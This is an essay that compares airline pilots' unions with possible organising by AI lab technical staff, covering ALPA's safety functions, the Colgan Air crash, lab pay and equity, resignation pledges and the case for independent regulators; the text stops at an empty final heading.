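# Whether AI lab technical staff could hold a safety role like that of airline pilots' unions

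## What pilots' unions do for air safety, and who works at AI labs

Airline pilots' unions bargain over pay and also work on safety. They back pilots who refuse unsafe flights, help run error-reporting schemes, take part in crash investigations and press governments for stricter rules. Could researchers and engineers at AI labs do the same? AI labs, or frontier AI developers, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The question became practical in 2026. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reported on 1 December that 1,200 staff at Google DeepMind's London office will soon vote on a union whose organisers want a right to refuse some projects on ethical grounds. Staff may also have limited time to act. *AI Worker Power Is Near Its Peak*, an essay in the newsletter Obsolete,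 argues that AI staff are irreplaceable for now but are automating their own jobs, so they will lose their leverage before other workers do.

### The Air Line Pilots Association and its safety role

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) is the largest pilots' union in the world, with more than 80,000 pilots at 42 airlines in the United States and Canada, according to Francis's *The Generations That Shape Our Union* (2026). Pilots at each airline elect a council to deal with that airline, and the national body supplies lawyers, engineers and lobbyists. A separate arm, the Air Safety Organization, runs safety and security programmes with more than 425 pilot representatives, according to SAG-AFTRA's short biography of the officer in charge, *First Vice President, ALPA*. Some airline pilots belong to other unions: those at American, Southwest and UPS each have a union of their own, and those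 at Horizon Air, a regional airline in the Alaska Air Group, belong to the Teamsters, a general union.

Five functions make up the safety role of a union like ALPA.

A pilots' union backs refusals by defending members who decline to fly because the aircraft, the weather or their own condition makes the flight unsafe. Each pilot holds a personal licence from the state and the captain has final authority on board, but the airline controls rosters, pay and discipline, and a union can help with those. In November 2026 the Teamsters sued Horizon over its treatment of tired pilots. The union complains that pilots who report fatigue at their home base must travel before they can rest (Ewing, 2026, *Teamsters Sue Horizon Air Over Pilot Rest Rules*), and it considers this change a breach of its contract (Ryan, 2026, *Horizon Air Pilots Sue Over Fatigue Protections*).

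Pilots notice many errors and near misses that nobody else sees, and they will keep quiet if speaking up could lose them their jobs. Protected reporting gives staff legal or contractual protection from punishment when they report errors and hazards, and the union's job is to make sure that protection holds. ALPA's *Colgan Air Flight 3407* (2019) recounts that when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air safety regulator, proposed that every airline adopt a formal system for managing risks, ALPA supported the plan but insisted on confidentiality and opposed any use of the data for discipline.

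Unions also join accident investigations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency separate from the FAA, investigates the causes of American air accidents and admits outside organisations with useful knowledge as "parties". A pilots' union can send pilots who fly the same aircraft on the same routes. They sit in the working groups and help interview witnesses, and the union files its own written account of what went wrong.

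Pilots' unions try to influence rules in legislatures and on the committees that advise regulators, where safety and self-interest often overlap. The Insurance Journal described a campaign by ALPA, the European Cockpit Association and others against airliners with a single pilot at the controls. The unions regard this change as dangerous, and it would also eliminate pilots' jobs. The overlap does not make the safety argument wrong, but it makes it easy for airlines to reply that the unions are protecting jobs.

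The remaining function is bargaining for terms that secure the other four, such as rest periods, limits on discipline and a procedure for disputes. ALPA negotiated 24 new contracts during the first four-year term of its president, Jason Ambrosi. *ALPA Elects National Leadership* (Vasile, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Strong contracts protect our ability to speak up when we see something wrong." The possibility of a strike backs these negotiations. At PAL Airlines, a Canadian carrier, 99% of eligible pilots voted and 99% of those backed strike action, according to *PAL Airlines Pilots Authorize Strike Action, Could Begin December 7* (Aero Crew News, 2026).

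### The Colgan Air crash of 2009

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and hit a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), the NTSB's accident report, lists the pilots' union ALPA among the parties to the investigation. Colgan's pilots had joined ALPA only eight weeks earlier and had no committees of their own, so the union sent staff engineers and more than 20 volunteer pilots within 12 hours. Colgan blamed the crew, while ALPA blamed the airline's training and manuals, according to AVweb's *Colgan Blames Pilots, ALPA Cites Training*. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the captain's wrong response to a stall warning. It thought fatigue had likely impaired both pilots but could not determine how much that had contributed.

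The FAA still went on to write new fatigue rules. In June 2009 it convened a committee of pilots, airlines and scientists, with ALPA as co-chair. In July 2010 Congress passed the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act, which ordered limits on flight and duty time and raised the qualifications for airline pilots. The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012), in force since January 2014, requires airlines to give pilots 10 hours of rest, including the chance to sleep for 8, before a duty period that includes flying.

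The rule excluded all-cargo airlines. The FAA had proposed to include them, but then estimated that this would cost $306 million, while preventing one fatal cargo crash would bring a benefit of $20 million to $33 million. U.S. Congress' *Safe Skies Act of 2026* (2026), a bill to end the exclusion, reached the House on the seventeenth anniversary of the 2009 crash, with ALPA's support.

ALPA credits its own advocacy for much of this. The fifty deaths, the victims' families and the NTSB's recommendations also added pressure for the same changes, so the union's share is hard to measure. One NTSB member also pointed out that neither Colgan nor ALPA had addressed pilots' long commutes in their submissions, although 70% of Newark-based pilots commuted.

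### What AI lab technical staff do

The counterparts of pilots at an AI lab are its technical staff, the researchers and engineers who train, test, secure and deploy its models. The term excludes office staff in sales, law or finance, and contractors, including the many people paid by the hour to write and grade sample answers.

Making a new model takes months. Before a large training run starts, researchers test ideas on small models to settle the design and the mix of data. Data engineers collect and filter text, code and images, and infrastructure engineers get many thousands of chips to work together as one machine. The main run, called pretraining, largely repeats one exercise on an enormous scale: the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce the error. Throughout the run, people take turns on call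 to watch the error rate, replace failed hardware and go back to a saved copy when something breaks.

After pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Other researchers then take over for post-training. They assemble examples of good answers and set up reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program, or another model, rewards success. The finished model's abilities and behavior depend a good deal on which tasks they choose and how carefully they write the scoring.

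Evaluators test the model, often while post-training is still going on. They check whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives its users or ignores its instructions. Red-teamers act as attackers and try to get around its safeguards. Security engineers guard the weights, since a thief with a copy and enough chips could run the model without the company's restrictions. Deployment engineers put the model on servers, add filters against dangerous requests and watch for misuse. Executives decide whether to release the model, with advice from the people who tested it. Employees may already have been using it inside the company for some time, so risk can begin before the public release.

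A member of staff could object or refuse at almost any of these points. A data engineer could decline to include detailed material on growing pathogens. A researcher could argue against starting a run until security improves, and someone in post-training could refuse to build tasks that teach a model to attack networks. An evaluator's position is perhaps the closest to a pilot's before take-off, because the company wants a judgement at a definite moment that the model is ready for release. The evaluator could refuse to sign a report that leaves out a bad result, or that rests on three days of testing when three weeks were needed. A deployment engineer could refuse to set the model up for a particular customer. Steinhorn reports that the DeepMind organisers want to be able to make this last kind of refusal, withdrawing their work from technology that governments could use for indiscriminate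 killing or surveillance.

Much of the work is shared, and a manager can often give a refused task to a colleague. An employee whose objection fails can appeal to someone more senior, make the objection public or resign. A participant in *What if AI safety employees unionised*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that people who resign lose whatever bargaining power they had with the employer.

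### How many there are, and how the labs pay them

No exact count of technical staff exists, because the occupation has no licence or public register and job titles differ between labs. The 1,200 people in the DeepMind ballot work in one office of one company. The largest labs together probably employ between several thousand and a few tens of thousands, depending mainly on how many of Google's and Meta's ordinary software engineers are counted. Far fewer people have the experience to carry out a frontier training run from start to finish. Even the highest estimate is small compared with ALPA's membership, and the labs compete hard for these workers. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind has not laid anyone off in years and its managers worry about departures. Steinhorn's interviewees also thought the technology moves too fast for the company to train replacements easily.

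Pay reflects that scarcity. Obsolete writes of "billion-dollar compensation packages", which can only describe a few star researchers, but ordinary technical staff also earn far more than most employees. Their pay usually combines a salary with equity, meaning company shares or similar units. The company promises the equity at the start and hands it over in instalments, which is called vesting. An employee who leaves loses any equity that hasn't yet vested.

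Suppose an engineer receives a $2 million grant that vests in equal quarterly parts over four years. If the engineer leaves after eighteen months, they keep $750,000 and give up $1.25 million, before any change in the share price. The same LessWrong discussion describes this as a serious obstacle to collective action, since one participant could hardly imagine a large fraction of lab employees giving up so much. Steinhorn also cites good pay and stock options as part of the reason unions are rare in the technology industry. In the United States, 3.7% of workers in computer and mathematical occupations belong to a union, compared with about 10% of other workers.

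### Collective bargaining and recognition

Collective bargaining is the negotiation of binding employment terms between an employer and a union acting for a whole group of workers, such as all the pilots at one airline or all the research staff in one office. The resulting contract normally covers both union members and non-members. A company can rewrite its own safety policy when the policy becomes inconvenient, but it cannot lawfully drop a term of a union contract on its own. If it tries, the union can enforce the contract. The Teamsters are relying on this in their suit against Horizon.

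Recognition is an employer's acceptance that a union bargains for a defined group of staff. The employer may agree to it, or the law may impose it, typically after a ballot. Employees can join a union that their employer doesn't recognise, and the union can still advise them, campaign and attract publicity, but the employer need not negotiate with it. The coming vote at DeepMind is about recognition.

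An employer that recognizes a union may have to negotiate over pay and hours but still be free to decide alone which products to make and whom to sell them to. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's management already believes its staff may bargain over holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. For pilots, working conditions and safety often overlap, because a limit on working hours is also a safety measure. A rule about when a lab may release a model looks much less like a traditional term of employment.

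### The differences usually raised

People who compare pilots with AI lab technical staff usually raise six differences:

- A pilot is on board when an aircraft crashes, while the harm from an AI model may fall mainly on people far from the lab.
- Pilots live chiefly on wages, while lab staff often hold equity that gains value when the company does well.
- The state licenses each pilot individually, and AI researchers need no licence to do their work.
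- Airlines operate under the detailed rules of a specialised regulator, while AI labs face a newer and looser patchwork of laws and agencies.
- The NTSB investigates air accidents independently of both the airline and the FAA, while AI labs largely investigate their own failures.
- A plane crash is sudden and public, whereas an AI model may cause diffuse harm, which is damage spread over so many people, places or years that no single event shows it and its cause is hard to trace.

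## Three answers: staff can act now, the comparison fails, institutions must come first

How much these differences matter depends on where a pilots' union gets its power. If the power comes from pilots being hard to replace, AI researchers may have more of it than pilots do, and their lack of a licence hardly matters. If it comes from sharing the danger with passengers, a union of AI researchers could be strong and still do little for safety. If pilots have influence mainly because regulators and investigators must deal with what they report, organising lab staff will achieve little until AI has similar regulators and investigators.

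### Staff can act now

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in "AI Company Employees Should Unionize" (November 2026) that scarce researchers need little legal protection to make a company negotiate. A lab that can't replace its researchers has a reason to negotiate even if no statute requires it. Most unions depend heavily on the law because an employer who can hire replacements for strikers has little other reason to negotiate.

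Nobody knows how many researchers are that hard to replace. In an essay for Brookings, the Washington research institute, the writer recalls an AI technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has since grown, but the writer argues that very few people can extend what the best models do, whereas thousands could fill most jobs at a company like Airbnb.

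In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, reviewed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers. He traced their successes to a coherent shared culture and to high demand for a small supply of talent. It also helped that labs, unlike car factories, cannot easily build up stock before a strike. A lab can keep selling its existing model while its researchers are out, but it has no reserve of future improvements, and its rivals will keep working. Belfield was unsure whether either the shortage of talent or the commitment to acting together would last.

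Sofia Liguori, a theoretical physicist who resigned from DeepMind over its military contracts, similarly told Steinhorn that Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance and that the companies "cannot afford strikes", but that no strike was close. Some DeepMind staff have considered a milder step, a research strike, in which they would continue lesser tasks but withhold work that would substantially improve a model. Managers would find this hard to detect, since research often fails for innocent reasons. That protects the strikers, but a company may not respond to pressure it hasn't noticed, so the strikers would have to announce the strike at some point.

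Garrison Lovely, the author of Obsolete, thinks AI companies drop voluntary promises once keeping them becomes expensive. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, for example, it agreed that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence the company built, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. The board met in 2015 and never met again. Lovely argues that without legislation, staff are among the few people who can "make capitulation cost more than resistance", and that they should act soon because they will lose this leverage once AI systems take over AI research. In May 2026 Lovely noted growing talk that this might happen within the year, but expected it to take longer.

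If Google turned down a military contract, a competitor might accept it. Lovely replies that the competitor's staff have leverage too, and that one successful refusal sets a precedent for others. But Lovely doubts that staff could divert the labs from their main project of automating human work, and expects staff to have more say over particular contracts. This concession only partly weakens the comparison with pilots, because a pilots' union also tries to stop particular flights and practices rather than aviation itself.

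Safety researchers may lose their leverage sooner than their colleagues. A threat to leave works only if leaving causes a problem that the lab can't solve some other way. *AI safety has 12 months left*, an essay published on LessWrong, estimates that safety researchers will remain scarce for perhaps another 12 to 18 months. It also raises the possibility that labs pay for safety research mainly to satisfy their star capabilities researchers, who make models more powerful. In that case, safety researchers have little leverage of their own, and an effective union would need the star capabilities researchers as members.

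Software engineers have been in a similar position. They had extraordinary power for decades, though almost none belonged to a union, because each was so valuable to their employer, as the novelist and technology critic Doctorow (2026) notes in *JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine's "Against Tech Oligarchy"*. In *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?*, an interview with Blanc (2026), the former tech organiser JS Tan describes how that power faded. Unhappy engineers could once leave for another job, so employers offered perks and discretion and often lived up to their staff's political values. From 2022, higher interest rates made companies less willing to spend, and many employers also wanted to end unrest among their staff. They began layoffs, and the engineers had no union contract to protect them.

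This history supports Alexander's claim that scarce workers can get a lot without legal protection. It also suggests that they should use their scarcity to win binding terms while it lasts. A contractual right to refuse certain work would remain in force after staff stopped being scarce, at least until the contract expired.

Liguori also argues that lab staff see the technology evolve before anyone else does, so regulation of AI cannot succeed unless they have the power to speak. Liguori's own employment contract barred researchers from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind for the rest of their lives. An outside regulator would have trouble learning about a problem from people bound by such a clause. After Liguori published the clause, DeepMind began looking at ways to amend it.

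*Unions for AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good, makes the most ambitious version of the case. Its author imagines a union with members at many labs and in several countries. Such a union could ask all the labs to slow down at once, so that no lab would fall behind by being careful alone. In reply to critics, the author argues that workers who join a union are more likely to care about safety than workers who don't, because unions have a history of promoting it, and that unionised workers are better organised to influence their employer. The author concludes that a union would encourage a culture of safety and might be able to put safety policies into practice.

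The second premise is hard to dispute. The first compares union members with colleagues who stay out, but the conclusion depends on how members compare with their managers. If members and non-members both cared less about safety than the executives did, both premises could be true and the union could still make the lab less careful.

### The comparison fails

Several people who commented on *Unions for AI safety?* thought this might happen. One thought the main question was whether AI workers want more caution than shareholders and bosses do. Another had discussed the idea with a couple of people at labs and came away unsure that a union would help. Researchers may want to go as fast as their managers, or faster, because they enjoy cutting-edge work, hope to change the world or own shares in the company. Some had left Google for companies like OpenAI because they found Google too slow and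 cautious.

A union could do harm even if its members were slightly more cautious than management, because unions also lobby governments. If the members were less cautious than legislators, their lobbying could weaken a law that would have done more for safety than any contract.

The post's author replied that critics should instead compare a company run by management alone with one whose management has to bargain with a union, and expects the latter to be more careful. This would follow if a release needed the consent of both management and the union, because the more cautious of the two could then block it. A union that bargains only over pay has no such veto, and might even prefer an early release if its members' bonuses depended on sales.

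Petitions are inconclusive evidence of what staff want. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed a letter saying that society may need the option to buy time to deal with the risks of automated AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter is good evidence that many staff worry about speed, but because their employers agreed with it, it is little evidence of whether staff worry more than their employers do.

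Another objection is that unions mainly protect their own members. Workers commonly organise over dangers to themselves, such as bad air in a mine or exhaustion in a cockpit, and much less often over pollution that spreads beyond the workplace. Unions in the fossil fuel industry have defended jobs that harm the climate, and police unions' interests can differ sharply from the public's. Pilots protect their passengers when they protect themselves, because they fly in the same aircraft. On this view, a union of AI researchers would look after its members well but leave the safety of outsiders to others.

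The union drive at DeepMind is a partial counterexample, because its organisers are worried about harm to outsiders. The war in Gaza was one of their main reasons for organising. But they object to the purpose of the work, whereas a pilot who refuses to fly with a faulty engine objects to the condition of the plane. The closest equivalent for AI staff would be refusing to release an ordinary chatbot after hurried testing, and staff who would refuse a military contract on moral grounds would not necessarily do that. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that staff in the United States worry more about AI's danger to humanity as a whole. If so, an American union might take more interest in testing and release.

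Companies also influence who is available to join a safety union. Recruiters may stop hiring safety-minded applicants if they come to think such people slow things down. Employers can also lay off the staff they already have, and Tan says the layoffs after 2022 deliberately targeted AI ethics teams and content moderation staff, among others. Cautious researchers also move to labs with a better reputation for safety, which leaves fewer of them elsewhere, so a union could be strongest at the lab that needs it least.

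#### A cartel of suppliers

Some economic objections would apply to any union. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of a safety union wrote that it is "generally bad for suppliers to collude to fix prices", whether the suppliers are companies or workers, and weakly favoured banning unions on the same grounds as other price-fixing. If cement makers agree to sell less, the price rises and builders lose. A lab and its customers lose in the same way if engineers agree to withhold their work until pay goes up.

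Another participant replied with the example of fishermen who share a lake. Each gains by catching more, but if they all do so the fish run out, so an agreement to fish less leaves everyone better off. The critic accepted that overfishing was different, because each boat harms the others, but preferred a tax on fish to an agreement among fishermen. A third person mentioned the economist Elinor Ostrom, whose *Governing the Commons* describes local arrangements that fit neither model, such as a town where fishermen took turns at the good spots.

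The AI safety case is more like the fishing example than the cement example. If every lab rushes because the others do, and the rush endangers people outside the industry, an agreement to withhold some work could reduce a harm that market prices don't reflect. The critic prefers a tax or a rule, but either would require a government willing to impose it, and Lovely's argument starts from the lack of legislation.

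The objection still has some force. A union strong enough to delay a model for safety reasons could also delay it for higher pay, and outsiders would find it hard to tell its motive. Airlines exploit the same doubt when pilots oppose single-pilot airliners. A union could reduce the suspicion by separating its safety demands from its pay claims, or by asking an outside expert to confirm that a hazard exists before it stops work.

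#### A pledge to resign instead of a union

The LessWrong post that began this discussion said AI safety has an "awfully union-shaped" problem. Researchers join a lab because of its safety promises and resolve to leave if it breaks them, but when it does, each finds that resigning alone would change nothing. The post doubted that a union could solve this problem, partly for legal reasons.

Suppose a lab has 300 researchers and could cope with losing 20 but not 100. Even if 100 would leave as long as the others did too, no one wants to be first, so the lab loses nobody.

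The author instead proposes a joint pledge, in which employees would sign identical contracts to resign if the company crossed certain red lines. Hundreds of private resolutions, each slightly different, would be much easier to ignore. A third party would hold the signatures, keep the names confidential and tell the employer only how many people had signed. Encryption might handle part of this. Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault, contacts a lawyer only after a certain number of people have named the same person, and a pledge could similarly stay sealed until enough colleagues had joined.

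Outsiders could also learn something about a lab from whether its staff signed. If people knew about the pledge, a lab with a reputation for safety but no signatories would look less trustworthy.

The threat has to be believable, because it is meant to deter managers without anyone having to leave. A manager considering crossing a red line will compare the profit from doing so with the cost of losing the signatories, multiplied by the chance that they leave. If crossing the line would earn $500 million and the departures would cost $2 billion, the pledge deters the company only if the manager thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the signatories will leave. The manager might well guess lower, because they would give up unvested equity and some would risk their visas. The author suggested that non-profits could offer jobs to people who would otherwise have to leave the country, but acknowledged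 that few could hire dozens of researchers at once.

Choosing the red lines is another problem. They have to mark events serious enough to make people resign, but early enough for resigning to matter. Nobody will give up millions of dollars over one worrying test result, and resigning after a disaster will be too late. The possible signatories also disagree about which risks are serious.

Even a carefully worded line leaves room for evasion, and the author expected an employer to look for every available caveat. For example, staff might pledge to resign if the company releases a model that has failed a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. The company could change the test, use the model only internally, or give it to selected customers and call this a trial. A third party could rule on such cases, but it would need the test results, and the company decides who sees those.

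Refusing a flight is a much more flexible tool than a resignation pledge. A captain can refuse one flight, explain why and fly the next day, so the consequences are small and captains can refuse over a modest doubt. A resignation pledge has only one penalty, which the signatories can use once. It suits a few extreme decisions and would be useless for an evaluator who wants three more weeks of testing.

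People who doubt that unions can form quickly enough have also suggested a looser association, like the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which veterans of the American atomic bomb project founded in 1945. Researchers at any lab in any country could join, even if most of their colleagues did not. Members could publish joint warnings and agree on what they would refuse to do, but an employer could dismiss them more easily than members of a recognised union.

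### Institutions must come first

The remaining view blames neither the motives of lab staff nor their bargaining power. It can be set out in four steps:

1. A captain's refusal stops a flight because the law gives the captain authority on board, and an airline cannot revoke the captain's licence.
2. A pilot's report can change an industry because people outside the airline read it, investigate and write rules.
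3. A union makes this system work better by protecting the people who report and by supplying expertise, but it can't replace the regulator or the investigator.
4. AI labs have no individual licences, and they largely investigate their own failures.

It would follow that governments should create these institutions before anyone expects a union of AI staff to act like ALPA. Until then, a researcher's objection would normally go to a manager, who could reject it without having to explain the decision to anyone outside the lab.

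This argument about unions is a reconstruction, because the writers who come closest to it discuss reporting systems, auditors and investigators but not unions. Many of them look to other dangerous industries for models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of this literature, describes proposals that borrow incident reporting and investigation from aviation and nuclear power. It finds that the writers who want to borrow safety regulation are quite optimistic.

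*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could oversee AI models in use, argues that unless airlines, regulators and investigators are separate, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. An airline may want to hide its mistakes, and so may a regulator that approved the faulty part or wrote the inadequate rule. An investigator such as the NTSB has less reason to protect either of them.

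*Beyond Training* draws here on Chatzipanagiotis, who wants to improve incident reporting under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Chatzipanagiotis would set up independent investigation authorities and separate reporting from liability, so that a report doesn't become evidence in a lawsuit against the company that filed it. A union could protect an employee from punishment for reporting, but it could do little about a company's fear of being sued, which also prevents reporting.

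The Boeing case shows the risk of having people check a company they depend on. The FAA lets some Boeing employees act on its behalf in approving aircraft. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of how outsiders could check AI labs, cites internal surveys in which 39% of these employees perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Managers often overruled the experts who did speak up, to keep production on schedule. The study concludes that auditors of AI labs must be independent of the labs.

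These employees had more formal authority than any AI evaluator has today, and they still lost many arguments. Their experience supports the view that inside experts need someone outside who can act on their warnings. But it also supports Liguori, because the employees knew about problems that an independent auditor might have missed without hearing from them.

Outside checks would be harder to design for AI than for aircraft. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) models its proposals on civil aviation's compulsory reporting and information sharing between companies and authorities, but warns that AI abilities change quickly and that experts disagree about what a test should measure. Airworthiness standards are much less contested. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends aviation's thorough documentation and outside validation, backed by legal penalties, but notes that an AI model may gain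 unforeseen abilities or pose risks during its development. While a pilot can point to a rule that the airline has broken, an AI evaluator may have only a professional judgement that a test was too short, which an inspector would have trouble backing without an agreed standard.

*Frontier AI Auditing* attributes part of aviation's safety record to another advantage, the close alignment between the industry's interests and the public's. Passengers who fear crashes stop buying tickets. Pilots therefore often ask for things that airlines already have commercial reasons to want. If an AI model harms people who never chose to use it, the lab that made it may lose few customers, and its staff would be asking it to spend money for no commercial return.

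People who want staff to organise now can reply that institutions will be created only if someone explains to legislators what can go wrong inside a lab and keeps pressing after public interest fades. Liguori's claim reverses the idea that institutions must come first, since it makes the staff's power to speak a condition of successful regulation.

Fortune (2026) reported in May that the DeepMind organisers were asking Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, and at the same time to accept an independent ethics oversight body and a right to refuse projects. A contract could create such a body before any government acted. But the body would depend on Google for information and probably for money, and DeepMind's previous ethics board met only once. The organisers could answer that nobody had the standing to insist on a second meeting, and that a recognised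 union would. Even so, a body created by contract would cover only one company, while the NTSB investigates accidents at every American airline.

### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement depends on facts, the most basic being what lab staff want. A useful survey would ask staff and managers about the same decision, such as whether to delay a release by a month after an ambiguous test, and would include people who never sign letters. It would also have to separate safety researchers from the staff with the most bargaining power. If the people with the strongest concerns are easy to replace, and the most sought-after staff have other priorities, the scarcity of their skills will do less for safety than Alexander and Lovely hope.

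The staff's leverage also depends on how long human researchers remain hard to replace. A union needs time to recruit members, win recognition and negotiate a first contract, and a new public investigator would probably take longer to set up. If AI systems take over most of the research within a year or two, the staff could lose their leverage before either the union or the investigator is working.

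A refusal by staff may not stop the work. The lab may be able to pass the task to another office or to an AI system, and if the whole lab declines it, a competitor may take it. Past campaigns provide some evidence on what a refusal can stop, as does the law, which determines whether staff can bargain over the release of a model or only over their pay and hours.

Finally, the case for building institutions first assumes that unions depend on regulators and investigators more than those bodies depend on unions. Aviation history can test this assumption by showing which came first and whether pilots had much influence over safety before regulators and investigators existed.

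## Who is exposed to the harm and who holds equity

What lab staff want from a union will depend partly on what they stand to lose. A pilot who takes off in an unsafe aircraft may die with the passengers, whereas a researcher who helps release an unsafe model will usually come to no harm and may own shares that rise in value if the model sells well. People who doubt that organised AI staff would do much for safety often rely on this contrast.

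### Sharing the danger

How much AI researchers share the danger depends on the harm. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too, so they share that risk just as pilots share the risk of a crash. Most harms would be smaller. A model might help criminals shut down a hospital's computers, or help an army choose targets in another country. The people who built the model are no more likely than anyone else to be in that hospital, and they almost certainly don't live in that country.

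If a faulty model caused 1,000 deaths, spread evenly over the 340 million people in the United States, an American researcher's own chance of dying would be 1 in 340,000. That is about the risk an average American runs on the roads in nine days, and few people would endanger their jobs to avoid it.

The two jobs also differ in how soon harm becomes apparent. A pilot finds out within hours whether a flight was safe. If a model causes harm slowly, the people who trained it may have sold their shares and moved to another company before anyone notices.

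### How much equity lab staff hold

Equity can discourage staff from refusing work on safety grounds. Employees who leave or are dismissed normally lose their unvested equity. They normally keep vested equity (though OpenAI's exit terms once put even that at risk), but it loses value when the share price falls, so its owners have a reason to dislike anything that delays a profitable product.

Staff at a private company can't easily sell vested shares, because the shares don't trade on an exchange. The company therefore occasionally arranges a tender offer, in which investors or the company itself buy employees' shares at a set price. The company decides when to hold the sale, who may take part and how much each person may sell. Fortune (2025) described these sales as a way for start-ups to keep talented people without going public, and reported that OpenAI limited participation to employees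 with at least two years at the company.

In October 2025 more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026). Sellers received about $11 million on average, and the average for those below the maximum was about $8 million. OpenAI completed another sale, of about $7 billion, in August 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 李's *IPO前再套现*. OpenAI's finance chief has told staff to expect a stock market listing in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026).

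OpenAI has also made it less costly to leave early. Many companies have a one-year cliff, so new staff receive no equity until they have worked there for a year. OpenAI dropped its cliff in December 2025, according to *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025). On a $2 million grant that vests quarterly over four years, someone who left after eleven months would get nothing with a cliff and $375,000 without one.

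Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. Its employees held about 1.8 billion options, which are rights to buy a share at a price fixed in advance, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. The options had an average purchase price of $2.91, so a typical option was worth about $80 at listing. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, put the total value at $232 billion, or $44 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees.

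That average is misleading, because people who joined early hold far more than recent recruits and some of the equity belongs to people who have left. Anthropic hasn't published the distribution, and outside estimates differ. The research firm Sacra estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had vested equity worth at least $1 million, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic即将上市* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The platform Hill.com, which Cameron cites, estimated that up to 2,800 people had equity worth more than $10 million and that about 600 had more than $100 million.

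Most of this wealth still depends on the share price. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and at $88.30 on the second, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). An employee with the average number of options and shares lost almost $5 million in one day. Such an employee may hesitate to back a public dispute over whether a new model is safe.

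Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. These trade on an exchange, so staff can sell them soon after they vest, without waiting for a tender offer or a listing. Alphabet doesn't report how much of its stock DeepMind's staff hold. Because Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, a delay to one AI model would probably affect its share price less than a similar delay would affect Anthropic's. DeepMind staff therefore have less reason to worry about how a delay would affect the share price, although they too lose unvested shares if they leave.

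Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition across the industry for the most sought-after researchers pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. These packages often include favourable vesting schedules, so the researchers whose departure would hurt a lab most may also have the least to lose by leaving.

### A stylised calculation

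Economists use the value of a statistical life to put a price on small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,400 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $14 million to prevent one death on average. American regulators use such a figure to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost, and the FAA made this kind of calculation before it excluded cargo pilots from its fatigue rule. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) set the value at $9.6 million for 2015. The example below assumes $14 million to allow for later growth in prices and incomes. Its other numbers are invented, and it counts only the person's own survival and money.

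| Who refuses | Cut in that person's risk of death | What the cut is worth to them | What refusing costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot whose pay is protected | 1 in 10,000 | $1,400 | Nothing |
| One researcher | 1 in 10 million | $1.40 | $1 million |
| Each of 1,000 researchers acting together | 1 in 100 | $140,000 | $1 million |
| Each of 1,000 researchers, at break-even | About 7 in 100 | $1 million | $1 million |

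The pilot gains $1,400 by refusing and loses nothing, so a purely selfish pilot would refuse. The lone researcher gives up $1 million of unvested equity for a benefit of $1.40. If 1,000 researchers act together and cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, each gains $140,000, still far less than the equity each gives up. They would have to cut the risk by about seven percentage points to break even.

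The figures in the example already favor collective action. If a thousand researchers each cut the risk by 1 in 10 million, the total reduction would be only 1 in 10,000. The third row uses a reduction a hundred times larger for researchers acting together, on the grounds that a lab can replace one researcher but not a thousand.

Even at seven points, a selfish researcher would do best by keeping their own equity while the other 999 gave up theirs. The group would need something that binds its members, such as a signed pledge or a union contract.

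Two of the assumptions are weak. Estimates of the value of a statistical life come from small risks, and nobody knows how well they apply to risk reductions of several percentage points. The figure is also an average for ordinary Americans, and rich people will pay more for safety. A researcher with $44 million might value their own life at $100 million, which would lower the break-even point to one percentage point. Wealth gives staff a reason to protect the share price, but it also makes any particular loss easier to bear.

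### Concern for other people

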